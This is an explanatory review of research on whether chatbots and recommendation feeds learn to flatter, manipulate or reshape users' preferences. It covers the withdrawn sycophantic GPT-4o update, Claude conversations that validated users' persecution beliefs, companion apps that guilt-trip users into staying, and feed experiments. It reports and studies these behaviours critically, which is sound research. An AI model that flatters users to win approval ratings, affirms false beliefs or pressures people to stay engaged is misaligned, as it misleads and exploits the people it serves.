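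A company could look for lasting changes in users by giving everyone the same chatbot after a test. Suppose one group used version 12 for three months while another used version 13, and the second group then switched to version 12. If version 13 had only been more enjoyable to use, the difference in use between the groups should soon disappear. If the difference lasted for weeks, version 13 had probably changed something in its users. Researchers would still have to find out what had changed and whether people welcomed it. Meta already assigns users to versions at random, so it could run this test by extending the comparison and following the same people after the switch.

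## Flattery and emotional pressure in chatbots in public use

Nie and colleagues could trace some of their chatbots' behaviour to training because they had Meta's training data, reward scores and earlier versions. With most released chatbots, outsiders can observe only the behaviour. A flattering or clingy reply may come from training on users' reactions, from the company's instructions to the chatbot, or from novels and online forums in the model's training data.

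### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is the update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI withdrew because of its flattery. The company released the update over two days, starting on Thursday 24 April 2025. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. This reduced much of the problem. On Monday the company began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

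OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes an attempt to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive. It attributes the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies to too much attention to short-term feedback.

The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training in more detail. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's replies, for example on whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies, so the new signal probably made the model more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the updated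 model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Even a slight bias in people's ratings could have this effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) analyses mathematically how training a model on a learned reward can amplify a bias in the human preferences behind it. In a standard simplified version of such training, suppose that people prefer a flattering reply to a plain one 55% of the time, and that the model flatters in 30% of its replies before training. Training then multiplies the odds of flattery by (55/45)ᵏ, where k is larger the more freely the model may move away from its starting point. Flattery rises to 34% of replies if k is 1, and to 76% if k is 10. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the weight of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so outsiders can't do this calculation for GPT-4o.

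### How the update passed its tests

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests the company used to decide on releases measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as the wrong call.

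The A/B test was a poor check for flattery. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. If flattery wins approval, it raises a model's score both in training and in the test that should catch mistakes.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it is the company's early assessment of its own failure. The update also added fresher data and changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed, and it has published no comparison that isolates the effect of the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Running a sycophancy test on the model with and without that signal would show how much it mattered. OpenAI may still have the versions needed for this test, because it normally tests adjustments separately before combining them.

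In May 2025 the company said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat problems with personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would let volunteers try some models before release and let users choose among several default personalities.

OpenAI also planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when training on feedback. As with clickbait, this would discourage flattery if people tired of it, but reward flattery if it brought them back.

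### What people reward when they ask for advice

This kind of flattery was common in chatbots other than the withdrawn version. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 widely used models on requests for personal advice and descriptions of harmful behaviour. The models affirmed what users had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

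That last figure needs some care, because the forum had condemned every post in the collection, so any disagreement with it counts as leniency. But the researchers report that their result also held against other baselines, such as judgements from online workers. According to an earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the GPT-4o model they tested dated from November 2024, five months before the update.

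Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the one closest to ordinary use, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. People who had talked to the approving version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. Yet they rated the quality of the replies 9% higher and their likelihood of using the chatbot again 13% higher.

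In the other experiments, people imagined being in a dispute and read a single reply. The effects were similar. Telling people the reply came from an AI system rather than a person made them trust it less but did not reduce its influence.

The weakness of these experiments is that they compared the flattering chatbot with one instructed to disapprove, so people may have been marking down criticism as much as rewarding flattery. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and note that people often read neutral replies as approval.

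In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic one received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Since they could also have avoided criticism by choosing the neutral chatbot, flattery must appeal to people for some further reason, though 45% preferred another chatbot. A company that trains one model on average approval would give that 45% the sycophantic chatbot too.

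The same paper's main finding, stated in its title, is about how people experience human company after using sycophantic AI. This is closer to a preference shift than most of the evidence on chatbots, because someone who finds friends more tiring may come to choose their company less often. The choice among three chatbots can't show whether this happens, because participants made it after a few short conversations.

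People often don't notice a chatbot's flattery, though they might withdraw their approval if they did. In an exploratory analysis, *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that people went along with a chatbot in 77% of the decisions where it used flattery and flagged the flattery in only 4%. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) showed people manipulative replies, including an overly generous guess at someone's IQ, and some preferred the flattering reply even though they recognised the flattery. In the online discussions about ChatGPT covered by *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), about 9% raised serious concerns, for instance that the chatbot would validate harmful thoughts, while other users valued it as a form of therapy.

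### Thumbs up in real conversations with Claude

Companies train chatbots on ratings from ordinary use, where nobody has chosen the topic or told the chatbot to flatter. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors, Sharma and McCain, are from Anthropic.

The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead someone towards false beliefs, that the person could hand moral judgements over to the AI, or that the AI could take over personal decisions and actions. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Its ratings fell within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard with only four levels.

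Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, which would be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

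When Claude supported false beliefs, it mostly did so through flattering agreement and seldom by inventing facts. In one group of conversations, users described being watched and persecuted, and Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof, using words such as "CONFIRMED". In another group, it wrote romantic messages for people to send and specified the emojis and how many hours to wait. Most of these users had asked for this kind of help, but some later regretted it, and a common complaint about the messages was that "it wasn't me".

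Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three forms, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs up more often than average.

This pattern held only partly when there were signs of actual harm. Ratings were still above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's words against their own values, largely because the researchers identified these cases by expressions of regret. Users can mark down a harm only once they have noticed it, as with the hidden booking errors in Williams and colleagues' simulations. A registered trial, *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, is designed to measure how much this affects ratings. Its participants answer questions, see an AI's answers and rate them,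 some before learning the correct answer and some after.

The ratings of Claude don't prove that users were rewarding the disempowering part of a conversation. Each rating applied to the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. People who bring a painful personal matter to a chatbot may give high ratings simply because they are grateful for attention. But the pattern appeared within every topic area.

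### Testing the reward itself

Sharma and colleagues could also investigate whether Anthropic's training favours these replies, which outsiders can't do. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. A preference model, the kind of reward model that companies train on judgements of which reply is better, then picked the answer it rated highest from larger and larger sets. If it favoured disempowering answers, their share of the picks should have risen as the sets grew.

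The share barely changed. This preference model had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it didn't show the bias found in users' raw ratings. But it also did little to discourage the behaviour, so training with it would probably leave the tendency in place. The test is limited because the grader that labelled the answers was inconsistent. All the answers also came from a finished model, so the result can't show how Claude acquired the tendency.

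In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common over the year, rising sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have been partly responsible, but the timing alone doesn't establish this. The increase continued gradually for months, and the researchers couldn't rule out that more vulnerable people had begun to leave ratings or that users had become more willing to confide in Claude.

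The study offers little evidence about lasting changes in preferences. The researchers found no confirmed case in which a user had adopted a moral judgement at odds with their own values. Such a change would rarely be visible within one conversation, and the researchers didn't follow users across conversations.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Makers of companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, have a more direct interest in how long people stay, because many earn money from advertising, subscriptions and extra features. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when a user tries to leave.

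The researchers tested six popular companion apps, with 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the companion's reply. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of these replies were manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The most common type suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others played on guilt, ignored the goodbye, or hinted at something the user would miss. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. It focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a declared social purpose.

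To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six prepared replies, and people could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange containing one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The neutral reply in this experiment was different from the one in the first.

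| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The paper describes the largest effect as a fourteenfold increase in engagement. The increase looks so large because hardly anyone wrote again after a neutral farewell. In absolute terms, the most effective reply gained about three messages and 82 seconds.

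The researchers read 250 conversations in which someone wrote back after a manipulative reply, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were only being polite. One told the companion that it had been "more than enough". Curiosity and anger helped explain why people kept writing, but enjoyment did not. The curiosity hook worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it didn't depend on an established bond. The tactics therefore delayed people's departure by a minute or so without changing their wish to leave.

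In the table, all five tactics keep people in the session longer than a neutral farewell does. But the possessive replies make people less likely to say they will keep using the app, while the curiosity hook has no detectable effect on this. If these stated intentions match behaviour, a company that selects tactics by testing for long-term use would drop the ones that users resent and keep the one they hardly notice.

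De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether developers wrote the tactics into the apps, the models learned them through optimisation, or they emerged as a by-product of fine-tuning. The contrast with Flourish suggests that a company's aims matter, but those aims could have their effect in any of these three ways.

Users may also be a source of clinginess. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and Character.ai advertises millions of characters created by its users. A user who writes a possessive boyfriend has designed his clinginess. If the app then promotes popular characters, and clingy ones hold people's attention longer, the app will spread clinginess even though nobody at the company asked for it and no model was rewarded for it. Upworthy's tests similarly selected among headlines that people had written.

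### Telling design, imitation and optimisation apart

Some definitions of sycophancy assume a particular cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o update describes it as a model's pursuit of human approval, which implies that training on approval is the cause. But a chatbot can flatter just as much because it was instructed to be supportive.

Instructions are the easiest source to check. A company could remove the system prompt and character description, repeat the same goodbyes and count the manipulative replies. Outsiders could run a rougher test by telling several freely downloadable models to be a friendly companion, without mentioning keeping users. They could then say goodbye 200 times and count the replies that pressure the user to stay. De Freitas and colleagues' experiment couldn't show whether instructions cause such replies, because the researchers had scripted the replies.

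To tell whether a model learned a behaviour through imitation or optimisation, researchers need to compare versions saved at different stages of training. A model that has learned only from human text may already beg people to stay when it plays a lover, because lovers in fiction do. If the behaviour becomes common only after training on users' reactions, optimisation is the more likely cause. But timing alone is not enough evidence, since Meta's chatbots came to use more emojis even when emojis couldn't affect the reward. A stronger test is to repeat the training without users' reactions and keep everything else the same.

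Researchers could also test the reward directly, as Sharma and colleagues did, by scoring pairs of farewells that differ only in an appeal to guilt. They would also need the company's records of which versions it compared and which measure it used to choose between them, since choosing between versions can also favour a habit.

The sources can also reinforce each other. Suppose that 4% of farewells are manipulative in a plain model, 12% with warm instructions, 10% after training on users' reactions, and 40% with both. Neither source alone would look alarming, and it would be a mistake to blame either one for the whole 40%. Only a test of all four combinations would reveal the interaction. OpenAI describes something similar in the GPT-4o update, whose changes each looked beneficial until the company combined them.

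All these tests should include the users most likely to reward the behaviour, who made up only 2% of users in one of Williams and colleagues' simulations.

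## Whether feeds in public use change what people want

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, has more than 400 million daily users, who spend an average of over two hours a day on it, according to *SWIM* (2026), a paper about how the app orders its videos. If software can change people's tastes slowly, users spend enough time on a feed like this for that to happen.

The claim that feeds change users can mean three things. A feed may change what people do, such as how long they watch. It may change what they like or believe, so that they would choose differently even without the feed. Or its software may have learned to cause such a change because the change raises its score. A company's ordinary tests measure behaviour, and experiments that survey users can detect changes in attitudes. To show that the software learned a strategy, researchers also need to know how the company trains it.

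### How companies train feeds

Most feeds choose what to show by predicting users' immediate reactions. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, explain that current recommenders do this whether they score items one at a time or as a list. At Kuaishou, where most of the researchers worked, separate models predict eight reactions to each candidate video, including watch time, likes, follows and comments. The app multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results, and shows the six videos with the highest totals.

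Long-term aims can still enter this kind of training. Xu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, describe a shift from short-term engagement towards goals such as return visits. These visits are sparse and only weakly connected to any single recommendation, so the researchers looked for immediate behaviours to use as proxies. Software trained on these behaviours optimises only one step ahead, yet it favours whatever tends to come before a return visit.

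Companies also choose between versions of a recommender using longer-term outcomes than those it is trained on. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes how Kuaishou tested a new recommender on 5% of its traffic for a week and judged it by time spent in the app and by seven-day retention, a measure of whether people keep returning. The better of two versions raised time in the main app by 0.54%, and the company extended the system to about a quarter of its traffic.

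The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) reports larger changes for the next system. Likes, follows, comments and shares rose by between 9.6% and 29.2%, while views of videos too new to have a track record fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in its lighter version. These changes in behavior could have happened without any change in tastes, if the new system just found more of the videos people already liked to react to.

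### Reinforcement learning on later rewards

A few companies have described using reinforcement learning, which can count later rewards directly. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes Facebook's software for applying it to products with up to billions of observations. Facebook said it had used the software over the previous year for several purposes, including "more meaningful notifications". Engineers rewarded the system when a user responded to a notification and penalised it when the user didn't, according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook open sources reinforcement learning toolkit Horizon* (2018).

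*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a YouTube system that adds up rewards over the next four to ten hours. The system nominates videos from a catalogue of millions, and a separate model ranks them alongside nominations from many other systems. Ten hours covers an evening's viewing, so the system could gain by starting someone on a series that night, but not directly from a taste that took weeks to develop.

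YouTube's method also makes it hard to learn a planned sequence. The system learns from records of what earlier recommenders showed, and engineers have to correct for the fact that it would have chosen differently. The full correction gives each record a weight, found by multiplying together:

- how much more often the new system would bring viewers into this situation;
- how much more often it would then choose this video;
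- how much more often it would make each of the recommendations that followed.

Chen and colleagues keep only the ratio for the video itself and drop those for later recommendations, because the product of all the ratios can vary enormously. Suppose the first episode of a serial leads to 60 minutes of viewing if the feed then offers the second episode, and to 10 minutes otherwise. If the old recommender offered the second episode 10% of the time, the first one led to an average of 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 10 = 15 minutes. A new system that offered it 90% of the time would average 55 minutes. Without the later ratios, the new system still estimates 15 minutes for the first episode and ranks it below a recipe video worth 20 minutes.

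Retraining can get around this obstacle. Recommending the second episode earns an immediate reward among people who have seen the first, so the next version will offer it to them more often, and records from that version will make the first episode look better. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) also describes a method that corrects for several recommendations in a row, which should make such sequences easier to learn from old records.

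In each of the live experiments at YouTube, both groups used systems with the same reward, so the experiments didn't test the effect of the horizon. One improvement raised viewing time by 0.85%. After another, people spent about as long on the site but watched 0.53% more videos, and the researchers concluded that users were "getting more enjoyment". Watching more videos in the same time could also mean that people gave up on them sooner.

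### Kuaishou's reward for coming back

Kuaishou's retention system optimizes over a longer period. Its main reward depends on how soon a person opens the app again, and each later gap between visits counts 0.95 times as much as the one before. A gap twenty visits away therefore has more than a third of the weight of the current one. In the earlier example where a taste took ten showings to develop, changing the user raised the total reward once this factor exceeded about 0.85. With one showing per visit, a system with Kuaishou's factor could gain reward from influence that takes many visits.

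However, the system has few ways to use that room, because it sets only the eight weights that combine the predicted reactions. It can make follows count for more or watch time count for less, but it can't choose to cultivate a particular interest, such as crime serials.

Cai and colleagues compared this system with an older way of tuning the weights. After 100 days, people in the test group opened the app 0.45% more often, or four to five extra times for every 1,000. The gap grew slowly for the first 80 days and quickly for the last 20. The researchers attribute this to the system's continued training, but users forming a habit could produce the same curve.

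They also tested whether looking further ahead helped, using a simulator built from Kuaishou's records. Simulated users returned after 2.00 days on average with a simple version that counted only the next gap between visits, and after 1.96 days with one that also counted later gaps. That improvement of about 2% leaves little to gain from influencing people over many visits, at least in that simulator.

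A later Kuaishou system has an objective that comes closer to rewarding attachment. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes optimising the long-run value of interactions between viewers and video creators. In a two-month test on 20% of users, the system raised average watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. Many viewers may be glad to have found a creator they like, but retention figures don't separate them from viewers who feel hooked.

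### When a longer horizon helps users

In one case, taking long-term effects into account led Google to show people fewer ads. In *Focusing on the Long-Term* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang studied how experience changes people's readiness to click on search ads. They showed two groups different ads for a while, then showed both groups the same ads and compared how often each group clicked. Any remaining difference must have come from what people had learned earlier.

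People who had seen poor advertisements became less willing to click on any advertisement. The researchers call this ads blindness. An extra advertisement could therefore earn money at once but lose some later. After accounting for the later losses, Google halved the amount of advertising in its mobile search results.

The study is good evidence that a service in public use can cause lasting changes in its users' habits. The change cost Google money, so considering longer-term effects gave the company a reason to avoid causing it. The same calculation would favour causing a change that earned money.

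More varied recommendations can also benefit a platform over a longer period. *ConAlign* (2026) reports a change that made Kuaishou's recommendations more diverse. In a test on 10% of users, the change raised the number of daily users by 0.069% (95% confidence interval 0.01% to 0.13%), with no loss of watch time. The paper adds that most changes to mature recommenders have negligible or negative effects on long-term engagement. If retention is that hard for engineers to raise, it will also be hard for software to learn which kinds of influence would raise it.

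### Displayed ratings

Laboratory experiments can measure preferences more directly than a platform's logs. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, review experiments in which people saw a predicted rating for an item before rating it themselves. The researchers secretly raised or lowered some predictions, and a one-star change moved people's ratings by about 0.35 stars in the same direction. This happened with films, television programmes, songs and jokes, even when people had just watched or heard the item.

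In experiments where participants could buy songs at a price they named, an extra star in the predicted rating they were shown also raised their offers by almost 20%, even though they had to listen to a sample first. Because they were offering money, the effect is harder to dismiss as careless use of a rating scale. But people may have treated the prediction as information about the song's quality, and few studies have checked whether the effect lasts even a day.

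This influence could make a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose someone would rate a film 3 stars on their own, but the software shows them a prediction of 4. They now rate it about 3.35, so the error shrinks from 1 star to 0.65 even though the software hasn't improved. If the software learns from that rating and predicts 3.35 for a similar person, that person will rate it about 3.12. In this simple case, the distortion shrinks with each round and would fade without new errors.

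In the reviewed experiments, recommending items without showing ratings had no detectable effect on how people rated them. The same is probably true of most short-video feeds, which show no predicted score, so choosing a video for someone may not by itself make them like it more. Showing people the average rating from other users did affect their ratings, about as much as showing them a personal prediction. The like counts on many feeds might have a similar effect, but the experiments didn't test them.

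In all these experiments, researchers chose the false ratings. The results show that what a recommender displays can shift the preferences people state, but not whether any recommender has learned to do this.

### Switching a feed's algorithm off

The largest field experiments on feeds have measured political attitudes. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 American election to replace the usual feed with one in date order for some of roughly 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. Over three months, the people with date-ordered feeds spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

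Liu, Hu and colleagues ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a video site they built to look like YouTube (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, 2025). The site showed real YouTube videos and gave recommendations that were either balanced or slanted towards one political side. The recommendations affected what people watched but had little effect on their views about policy. The researchers argue that the burden of proof now lies with those who say algorithms polarise people.

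Both experiments support the claim that feeds change behaviour. Their main weakness as tests of attitude change is that participants had already used algorithmic feeds. Years of use may already have changed someone's attitudes, and a few months of seeing posts in date order may not reverse that.

### Switching it on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could test this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* because X, formerly Twitter, let people choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About three quarters of the 4,965 people who finished had used the algorithmic feed before, so the experiment switched the algorithm off for some people and on for others.

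The table gives the effect of each switch in standard deviations. Positive numbers on the political attitudes mean a more conservative or pro-Kremlin view.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 (not significant) |
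| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| All policy and news attitudes together | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

Among the roughly 1,200 people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively than those who stayed. The overall shift of 0.12 is about a third of the shift Velez and colleagues measured right after one openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot.

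The researchers think the asymmetry arises because people follow accounts they discover through the algorithm and keep following them afterwards. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. The share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds would be 9 percentage points higher than in the comparison group. Switching the algorithm off therefore leaves part of its influence in place, which could also explain the null result at Meta.

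Another possible explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed differ from those who accept the default in ways the survey didn't measure, such as wanting control. The results also seem to come from Republicans and independents, since Democrats' views hardly changed, though the sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

### Weeks and years

An experiment that lasts weeks can easily miss a slow effect. Suppose a feed shifts an attitude by 0.01 standard deviations a month. After seven weeks the shift would be less than 0.02, well within the margin of error of about ±0.085 on the X experiment's combined measure. A null result at that point would be consistent with either a large long-term effect or a much smaller one. The shift would reach 0.6 after five years if none of it faded, but could never exceed 0.1 if a tenth of the accumulated shift faded each month.

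Some attitudes may also take longer to change. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues shift more quickly than political identities, which could explain why partisanship stayed the same on X. None of these field experiments measured tastes in entertainment, which might change faster or slower than either.

Experiments on individuals also miss effects that reach everyone. If a ranking algorithm leads journalists or politicians to post angrier messages, people in both the treatment and control groups will see those messages, so comparing the groups won't reveal the effect. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people left Facebook altogether in 2018 and became less polarised. But leaving Facebook removes far more than the algorithm, so the result can't show how much the ranking contributed.

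The existing experiments put a fairly tight limit on how large the effects of changing a feed could be within weeks or months. Because of these gaps, they put only a very loose limit on the effects that years of use have already had. The gaps are not evidence that large, slow effects exist.

### Better matching or exploited weakness

Engagement can rise because a feed matches people's wishes better or because it reaches them in a weak moment. Asking people is one way to tell. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues had about 800 Twitter users rate posts that the algorithm had picked for them and posts from their chronological feeds. People slightly preferred the algorithm's picks overall, but not its political picks. Of the political posts the algorithm picked, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52%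 of those in the chronological feeds.

So the ranking favoured some posts that people would not have asked for. This gap between what people engage with and what they say they want can exist without any change in what they want.

Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, looked for the same gap with simulated users. They first recorded how likely each user was to click each item when it appeared alone, then let a recommender choose and order the items and measured what share of clicks went to the user's initial favourites. If clicks rise while that share falls, the recommender has not gained clicks by serving the user's initial tastes.

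In one of their examples, a traveller's favourite journey is fast and expensive. The list also has a slow, cheap journey and a decoy that is slower and more expensive than the cheap one. When the favourite is at the top, users click on 25.6% of the options. When the cheap journey and the decoy are at the top, users click on 26.4%, and the favourite's share of the clicks falls from 50% to 24%.

The decoy makes the new order profitable. When the researchers replaced it with a middling journey, moving the favourite down the list cut its share of clicks by about as much as it had with the decoy, but total clicks stayed the same. The lower position draws people away from the favourite, and the decoy makes the cheap journey look like a better deal.

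Zhu and colleagues also built simulated users from real records, including purchases and other responses in games by the Chinese company NetEase. These users clicked on 55.2% of the items shown by a reinforcement learning program rewarded only for clicks, and on 43.8% of those shown by a system that ranked items by users' initial tastes. But only 57% of the clicks the program received were on initial favourites, compared with nearly 100% for the ranking system.

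Ordinary recommenders, which learn to predict clicks from old records, mostly reproduced the patterns in those records. When more of the records came from a manipulative recommender, the new one generally got more clicks, and fewer of them went to favourites. Models that considered the whole list learned the decoy pattern more readily than models that scored each item separately. A feed that predicts only the next response could therefore learn a manipulative technique from an earlier system's records without doing any planning itself.

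The researchers conclude that real users "can also be heavily manipulated", but their tests used models of users, and reinforcement learning is good at finding the mistakes in a model. Users who click on something other than an initial favourite may also have made a welcome discovery. The published version, *Understanding or Manipulation* (2024), states the main finding more cautiously than the first. It says that a high click rate "does not necessarily mean" a better understanding of what users initially preferred.

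### From an effect to a learned strategy

The X experiment is the best evidence that a public feed can shift attitudes, but it doesn't show that the algorithm learned to shift them. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one. If the algorithm promotes whatever gets reactions, and conservative activists get many, it would show their posts even to people whose opinions could never change. The shift in opinion would then be a side effect of promoting popular posts.

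People at the company may also have favoured some content deliberately. Gauthier and colleagues note that their results depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, Elon Musk. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing posts when Twitter introduced it in 2016, long before Musk bought the platform. Deliberate favouritism under Musk is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation, but the earlier study doesn't show what the algorithm had learned.

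A recommender that had learned to manipulate preferences would produce more specific evidence, like the rarely clicked posts that Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender used to polarise partisans. On a real feed, researchers would look for recommendations that reduce engagement at first, increase it later by changing the person, and go mainly to people who can be changed. None of the field experiments looked for this pattern.

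### What platform data could show

A company that uses reinforcement learning in its feed could train two copies of the system on the same records, one rewarded only for the next response and one rewarded for later responses too. It could compare what each copy recommends to the same people. If only the second copy showed them unpopular items that tended to shift their tastes, the reward for later responses would be the likely reason. Cai and colleagues made such a pair for their simulator but reported only how soon people came back and how many returned.

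The company would also have to show that the shift in taste causes the later rise in engagement. It could give some users the same early recommendations but keep their later feed from adapting to their new tastes. If the extra engagement disappeared, the system had been gaining engagement from the changed tastes. If it remained, the early recommendations probably raised engagement in some other way, such as by making the app more enjoyable from the start.

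Companies already run comparisons long enough to detect slow changes. *KuaFu* (2026) describes a shopping recommender whose operators kept 5% of users on the old system for ten months and found that the new one raised sales by 1.37%. The same design could include surveys of what people like and whether they are glad to like it. At the end, the company could put everyone on the same system, as Google did with its advertisements, and see which differences between the groups last.

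Experiments on new users would be especially informative because these users have not already spent years with the platform's algorithm, although they might have used one elsewhere. A platform could give some of them a chronological feed from their first day and others an algorithmic one.

Outsiders lack the data to do most of this research. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) tried to test whether Amazon's book recommender had made it harder over time for customers to change their preferences, but had only a biased fraction of the data that the recommender uses. Ratings show which books people read and liked. To tell whether the recommender changed people's tastes, researchers also need to know which books it showed them, and they need data on customers who were shown different books for comparison.

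## Objectives and rules meant to remove the incentive

If a system influences people because its objective rewards it for doing so, changing the objective should stop the influence. Such a change therefore also tests that explanation, and any influence that remains must have another cause. The penalty on Carroll, Dragan and colleagues' simulated recommender was one such test. Filtering a chatbot's training data left the reward for pleasing users in place, so it did not test the explanation, and harmful behaviour often returned in another form.

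### Scoring by original tastes

Carey and colleagues redesigned the news feed in their causal diagram so that its reward depends on the clicks predicted by a model of the user's *original* opinions, rather than on the user's actual clicks. The system can still change the user's opinions, but doing so no longer affects its reward.

In the two-item example, always showing B earned 8.5 clicks over ten steps and always showing A earned 5.0. Judged by the user's original tastes, B is worth 0.4 at every step, so always showing it now earns 4.0, while always showing A still earns 5.0. Each showing of B earns 0.1 less than showing A and no longer leads to higher rewards later, so the system has no incentive to change the user's tastes.

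The influence may remain, however. If B starts at 0.55, it earns 5.5 when scored by the user's original tastes and beats A, so the system shows it and the user's taste still rises to 0.9. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised this kind of problem with the redesigned feed in *Counterfactual control incentives*. A system can push people's opinions in a consistent direction without any incentive to do so, if the posts that score well also happen to change people.

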